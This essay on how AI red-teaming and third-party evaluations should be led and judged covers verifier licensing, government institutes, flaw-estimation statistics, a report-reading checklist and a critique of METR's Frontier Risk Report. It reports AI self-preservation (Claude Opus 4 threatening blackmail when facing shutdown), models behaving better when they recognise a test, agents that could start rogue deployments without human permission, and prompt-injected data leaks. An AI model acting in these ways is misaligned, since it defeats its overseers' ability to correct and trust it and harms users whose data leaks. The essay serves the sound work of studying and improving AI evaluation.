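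Many of the bodies in the proposal do not exist yet. It calls for separate bodies to license verifiers, certify their staff, manage the money and settle disputes over access, as well as institutions to check the testing methods. That may be reasonable for the models that hundreds of millions of people use, but it would be far too expensive for a small shop's chatbot. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many products need no independent verification. They work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, including Humane Intelligence, so they have some interest in a larger market for it.

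A US federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Verifiers have good reason to want this protection, since a rich developer could ruin a small verifier with a weak case, much as X Corp. tried to punish the Center for Countering Digital Hate. But most bad audits are probably not wilful, and a verifier that became lenient without realising it would be immune. A better law would block developers' suits over honest but unwelcome findings and let outsiders sue if careless testing damages their systems.

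These laws can weaken during drafting. The legislative summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor can therefore sign a lenient report and start job talks with the company a few days later. The law does let the public report misconduct by registered auditors, and it protects auditors' employees who blow the whistle.

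Licensing could also shut out useful testers. California's definitions seem narrow enough to avoid this, because the register covers people who audit compliance with state law on someone else's behalf. A newsroom testing a chatbot for its own story or a hobbyist looking for jailbreaks should not have to register. Other states would do well to keep that distinction, because a developer could otherwise dismiss a critical tester as unlicensed.

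### Where government institutes fit

Governments can test models themselves as well as license others to do it. Their staff can hold security clearances, which let them compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons. A university group could not make that comparison, and most people would not want it to. Government institutes also don't depend on developers for contracts.

Government bodies that test AI models have widely varying legal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts, demand access and fine developers that refuse. UK AISI and the American CAISI rely mainly on agreements with developers. They may get early access and useful technical help, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, but a developer can refuse access or limit it to a few days. They therefore have some of the same reasons as METR to stay on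 good terms with developers.

Politicians can also influence what an institute works on. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A government is entitled to set priorities for a small agency, but someone else then has to test for discrimination. Officials may also withhold findings for political reasons, as NIST reportedly did with its red-team report.

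*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems in other industries to decide how to divide this work. It recommended that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of a company's governance and security. The paper recommended this division because the most sensitive tests involve dangerous information and developers' safety claims are expensive to verify.

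This seems a sensible division, but it needs a capable public body. Stein and colleagues thought such a body might need hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU. The body also needs a legal right of access, or it will do the most important tests on the developer's terms. Black-box testing should stay open to people without government approval, because some of the failures they find will embarrass the government as well as the developer.

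The federal draft would create a further conflict of interest by making CAISI, which already tests models itself, the main licensing body for verifiers. If a private verifier found a flaw that CAISI had missed, CAISI would have a motive to question the verifier's methods. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that the licensing body do no evaluations. They add that it need not belong to the government, and that it may be wise to protect it from political changes and public-sector pay limits. Their example is ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees.

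### Who can punish each leader

A developer can face action from courts, regulators, its board and its customers. The board can act fastest, because it can stop a release or dismiss an executive without proving anything in court, but its members may share the executives' interest in growth. Courts are more independent but take much longer. By the time a judge rules on the tests that OpenAI ran in July 2026, the company may have replaced the models several times.

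Nonprofit evaluators answer to their donors, who may withdraw support if the work is careless. They also answer, less formally, to the developers that give them access, who may withdraw it because good work produced unwelcome results. A separate licensing body is useful because it can penalise careless work whether or not the results were welcome.

Academics answer to their universities, peer reviewers and rival researchers, who can damage a reputation by showing that a result is wrong. Journalists answer to editors and, if they publish something false and damaging, to the courts. Campaign groups answer to their directors and donors, but the donors may like exaggerated findings. Government institutes answer to ministers and legislators, who can easily punish embarrassing work but are less able to recognise bad technical work.

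An anonymous hobbyist answers to almost nobody. The developer can close an account, and police can investigate a crime if they can find the person responsible. This matters little for ordinary jailbreaks, because others can check the tester's claim, but much more when the tester controls an agent that can send messages, move money or reach other people's computers. A developer that offers such an agent for public testing should keep it inside a simulation, or at least find out who is using it before connecting it to real systems.

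## Choosing who leads a test, and judging the report

The furniture shop has to choose someone to test its chatbot now, before legislators have decided who is responsible for what. In a few weeks, it will have to decide how much of the tester's report to believe.

### How to choose a leader

The first step is to identify the decision that the test must inform. The shop may be deciding whether to switch the chatbot on, whether to let it grant refunds, or which of two suppliers to use, and a test that is good enough for one decision may be useless for another. Before testing begins, the shop should write down which results would change its mind, because if none would, it is only buying publicity. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to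 protect AI companies than people".

All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led the organisers to hold back the model. The organisers may have been right to release the models, since they took other steps to reduce the harm. But if nobody sets a limit beforehand, almost any result can seem acceptable once the launch date is close.

The next step is to work out what evidence would answer the question and who can get it. An ordinary account shows what a customer will see, but only the developer can supply records of past conversations or a version of the system without safeguards. If an ordinary account will do, the best leader is usually someone who doesn't need the developer's permission. The necessary expertise may have little to do with computers, since a pharmacist will spot a dangerous dose that a security engineer would miss.

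The shop should then ask who gains if the test finds a flaw and who gains if it misses one. The leader's job title doesn't reliably show this. In May 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave several models access to a fictional man's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly, which most of the press coverage didn't emphasise. The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, said he wanted to educate people with a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". He had a strong reason to find a flaw even though he was working on a developer's study.

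That July, UK AISI criticised tests of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. The researchers' defence was that extreme examples reveal what a model can do in particular circumstances. That is true, but such examples are weak evidence of how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

Since every leader has some bias, it makes sense to choose one whose bias makes the more harmful mistake less likely. If a missed flaw could kill somebody, someone who gains from finding it should lead the test, because others can check an exaggerated finding by repeating the attack. If a false accusation would do more damage, someone with no stake in the result should grade the answers.

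Finally, the choice of leader depends on how dangerous it would be to publish the findings. A test whose findings could help an attacker needs a leader who can keep secrets and reach an official with the power to act. If the findings would only embarrass the company, the leader should be free to publish them.

These considerations will often favour different people. Feffer and colleagues observe that conflicts of interest may stop internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while external teams may recommend it but have no power to block it. One solution is for an outsider to lead the test and the developer to supply the material that only it has. The final report then records what the outsider recommended and what the developer did about it.

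### Four questions and who should lead

A government institute with security-cleared biologists should lead tests of whether an unreleased model helps people make biological weapons, because a missed danger could kill many people, the developer wants to launch the model, and a detailed public report might itself be dangerous. The developer should support the institute by providing a version without safeguards and enough time to test it.

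The institute needs to know how much the model adds to what people can already find, because an alarming answer may only repeat facts available in a library. It could run a randomised trial on a harmless stand-in task, giving some volunteers the model and others only the ordinary internet, and compare how far each group gets.

The institute's own questions may also be sensitive, since they could reveal what officials know or fear. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to address this kind of problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes their claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and reports that they expect this to matter most in cybersecurity and government-run tests. The pilot covered benchmarks, so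 it is not yet clear how well the method would work for a red team that changes its questions as it goes.

This choice has two problems. An institute such as UK AISI tests by agreement, so the developer can offer it a few days or no access, and the public would have to take its verdict largely on trust. The institute could reduce both problems by publishing its conclusion, the time it had and any requests the developer refused, while leaving out the biological details. A developer leading the test would need the same secrecy and would also have a financial interest in the result.

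**How does a companion chatbot treat a suicidal teenager?** People use companion chatbots as friends or partners, and some teenagers confide in them. A children's organisation should lead this test, with clinicians writing the conversations and grading the replies. The testers need only ordinary accounts, and the organisation can publish its findings if it removes anything that could hurt a reader. Because these chatbots are designed for long relationships, some of the test conversations should last for weeks. The testers should also fix their prompts in advance, so that nobody can accuse them of keeping only the worst ones.

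The weakness of this design is that an adult following a script may not talk like a suicidal teenager. A real teenager may joke, drop hints or talk about homework for a fortnight before raising the subject, so the testers could find rare failures and miss common ones. Nobody should recruit vulnerable children to make the test more realistic. The developer can instead give independent researchers privacy-protected figures on real conversations, such as how often the chatbot gave a hotline number after a user mentioned self-harm. If those figures look much better than the test results, the clinicians may need to rewrite their script, but the developer should still fix any faults the test found.

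**Can an attacker make a deployed agent leak data?** The developer should lead this test, with the public helping through a bounty. Leaks anger paying customers, so the developer has a commercial reason to find them, and it can repair the agent as soon as it does. It can also build a realistic copy filled with invented customers, so that hundreds of strangers can attack the agent without endangering anyone's data. If each invented address is unique, finding one outside the system is strong evidence of a leak.

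The developer would be judging reports about its own product, so the bounty needs an independent judge and a right to publish after the repair. The copy may also differ from the live agent, so a small contracted team should use invented accounts to repeat the successful attacks on the live system.

Whoever leads should not draw a broad conclusion from a narrow test. CSET gives the example of an office assistant that reads email and might obey hidden instructions to send out private data. Testing for that would not fully represent the risk of the same assistant destroying the company's digital infrastructure on its own, because the people involved, the harm and the consequences are different.

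**Does a service fail speakers of a minority language?** If a council in Wales has a chatbot that answers questions about school places in Welsh and English, a group of Welsh speakers, perhaps from a local university, should lead the test, since they can tell a clumsy answer from a misleading one. The council can support them by supplying the correct answers and paying a fixed fee before the work begins.

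The group should put the same questions in both languages, because a chatbot that gives bad answers in Welsh may give equally bad ones in English. With 200 questions in each, a difference between error rates of 12 per cent in Welsh and 10 per cent in English could easily be due to chance. A difference between 25 and 10 per cent would be hard to explain by chance.

The main objection is that the group can represent only the Welsh speakers it knows. University staff probably write standard Welsh, while a farmer might write as he talks and switch to English halfway through a sentence. The group could then report that the service works well when it does so only for the people who needed the least help. Recruiting some testers through libraries and livestock markets would cost little and make the result much more useful.

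### What two independent teams reveal together

A single team can report how many flaws it found but has little idea how many it missed. Two teams that search separately can estimate the number missed from the overlap between their findings. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, then count how many of those turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in the furniture chatbot, another finds 30, and 12 flaws appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 30 per cent. If it found the same share of all the flaws, its 30 findings must be 30 per cent of the total. Writing *a* and *b* for the numbers that the two teams found and *m* for the overlap, the estimated total is

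*ab*/*m* = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The teams found 58 different flaws between them (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain unseen. This estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12 flaws. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the 90 per cent range for the true total is roughly 75 to 150.

The larger problem is that the method assumes each flaw has the same chance of turning up on the second list, whether or not the first team found it. But flaws that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

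Shared blind spots are the extreme case. Suppose the chatbot has another 50 flaws that appear only when customers write in Polish, and neither team has a Polish speaker. The two lists and the estimate of 100 would not change, but the true total would be 150, with 92 flaws unseen instead of 42.

The result can look even better when teams share ideas. If they had swapped tips during the test and found 24 flaws in common, the formula would give a total of 50. The teams would have found 46 different flaws and would seem to have missed only four.

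The estimate can also be too high. This would happen if one team concentrated on refunds and the other on leaked addresses, because they would have few findings in common. To get a meaningful figure, the shop must give both teams the same scope and keep them apart. It must also settle what counts as one flaw before comparing the lists, because a team that lists twenty wordings of one trick separately could distort the calculation.

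Two teams with different backgrounds will probably find more flaws, but two similar teams with the same instructions fit the formula better. If the shop can afford only two teams, it should choose different ones, because finding flaws is more useful than estimating how many are left. It should then treat any estimate with particular care.

### What a test with no failures can establish

If testers draw their trials at random from real customer conversations and report no failures, the result puts an upper limit on how often the chatbot is likely to fail.

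Let *r* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *r* gives approximately

*r* = 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1 per cent, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in 300 trials more than 95 per cent of the time. Whether 1 per cent is low enough depends on the harm and the number of users. In a million conversations, it would mean 10,000 failures, which might be tolerable if they were spelling mistakes but not if they were bad advice to suicidal children.

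Testing for rare harms soon takes an impractical number of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts would pass this test 59 per cent of the time, and one that does so half as often would pass 77 per cent of the time. A pass therefore does little to show which of the two models was tested. The test is much more useful for more common harms. If the two models failed once in 100 and once in 200 attempts, the safer one would be almost 14 times as likely to pass. Kaur works for the research lab of a security company, which may benefit from doubts about simple benchmarks, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

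This arithmetic assumes that conversations are picked at random, so it doesn't hold against an attacker who reads each refusal, changes his approach and shares whatever works. A phrase that would turn up once in ten million ordinary conversations might succeed almost every time for somebody who knows it. The 300 clean trials would then describe the risk from ordinary customers accurately, but they wouldn't show that the system is safe from attackers.

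A fairer unit for that danger is a whole attempt by a skilled team, lasting a week or more. The figures are much less comforting. If ten equally skilled teams each spent a week on the chatbot and all failed, the 95 per cent limit on the next such team's chance of success would still be about 26 per cent. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too crude for so few trials, so this uses the exact formula.)

A good team can nevertheless provide a lot of evidence. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team would break 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A simple test for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. But if the team would instead break 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure to break a model would cut the odds by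 only a third. A red team's record of successful attacks is therefore a poor guide to how much its failures tell us about a model's safety. The team should also try its methods on models with known flaws, then on the repaired versions.

Extra trials don't help if a model recognises the test and behaves better during it, a danger Apollo Research (2026) also describes. Even if the model doesn't recognise the test, the results may not apply to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to learn much about a model's behaviour outside the specific settings of a test.

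### A checklist for reading a report

When Feffer and colleagues examined red-teaming in 2024, a company could say that it had red-teamed its model without explaining what that involved. Organisers often gave no details of how they had dealt with the risks, and none published the full cost of an exercise. In 2026 evaluators are more likely to describe their access at length, which can make a report seem more convincing than it is. Brookings, a think tank, made this objection in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Evaluators who were given desks, laptops and every checkpoint may still have spent their time on the wrong question. Access makes it possible to find a flaw, but readers also need to know what the evaluators did with it.

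It helps to start with the claim the test is meant to support. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends two questions from her training as a scientist: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? A developer might claim that its chatbot is safe for children based on its answers to 500 single questions in English. Those results could support a claim about such questions, but not one about a child who talks to the chatbot every night for a month.

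Seven more questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. **Who chose the scope?** A developer that chose it may have left out the most embarrassing subject. A good report also names the risks that nobody tested.
2. **What did the developer refuse?** Look for a list of the materials, staff and model versions that the testers asked for and did not get.
3. **How much time did the testers have?** Count working days with the finished model, leaving out any time they spent waiting for access.
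4. **Who paid?** Include free computing, travel and the prospect of another contract.
5. **Who could cut text?** Find out whether the testers could say that a cut affected their conclusions.
6. **How many attempts did they make?** Ten successes in 20 attempts and ten in 20,000 describe very different models.
7. **Did anyone retest the fix?** The best answer names the new version and gives its remaining failure rate.

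The number of attempts is useful only if somebody graded them properly. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many successful jailbreaks. When people read the answers, they found that most were refusals. The grading software had looked only for the harmful phrase, which the refusals repeated. The paper estimates that simple graders like this catch about 90 per cent of real successes but also flag about 30 per cent of harmless answers.

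Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attacks on the furniture chatbot succeed. The grader would catch about 18 of them and wrongly flag 294 harmless answers. The report would then list 312 successes, of which only about 6 per cent were real. Readers should therefore look for a sample that people regraded, and preferably for the full record of prompts and answers, with anything dangerous removed.

Hours of work can be just as uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper whose subtitle mentions "thousands of hours" of red-teaming, estimated the total from the testers' activity and their survey answers. It acknowledges that people may have overstated their hours. The method is reasonable, but readers should treat the total as an estimate rather than a timed record.

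### Applying the checklist to METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, examined whether the AI agents that developers use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

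METR developed the process with the companies' staff and limited it to this one danger. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, so its findings apply to the agents of that time, not to later models. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and much private information about how they used and monitored them. The executive summary does not list refused requests. METR said that future assessments needed clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor.

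The payment question has a fairly good answer, since METR's *Featured Research* lists this report among the work for which it takes no fee.

The companies had some control over the text of the public report. They had no right to approve it, which METR called an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could remove or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR mentioned a cut only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. The companies also saw a draft a week before publication, after which METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

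The most unusual term allowed a company to leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information. A fifth company could have joined, disliked what METR was finding and left without readers ever knowing. The term also gave METR a reason not to upset the four that stayed. METR disclosed that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An editor who didn't need the companies' goodwill might have made many of the same cuts, but readers can't check which ones.

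The question about attempts applies less well to this report, which was a broad risk assessment. Part of the evidence came from a red-team exercise inside Anthropic, which an Anthropic employee had initiated separately. Readers who want to rely on that exercise should check its scope and number of attempts. On retesting, METR tentatively planned a similar assessment in late 2026. That assessment would be most useful if METR retested the weaknesses it found in the spring and reported which ones the companies had fixed.

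METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the work "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date". That may be true, but METR was judging its own work, and the report also warns that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

The companies' influence could have made the report milder than the evidence justified, but it is hard to see how it could have made the report more alarming. This makes it easier to trust the finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, although METR's staff may already have been inclined to worry about this risk. The Hugging Face attack two months later also suggests that the warning was not far-fetched, even though OpenAI had started those agents itself. The more reassuring finding, that the agents could not have made such a deployment highly robust, warrants more caution because a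 missing detail or withheld document would have mattered most there.
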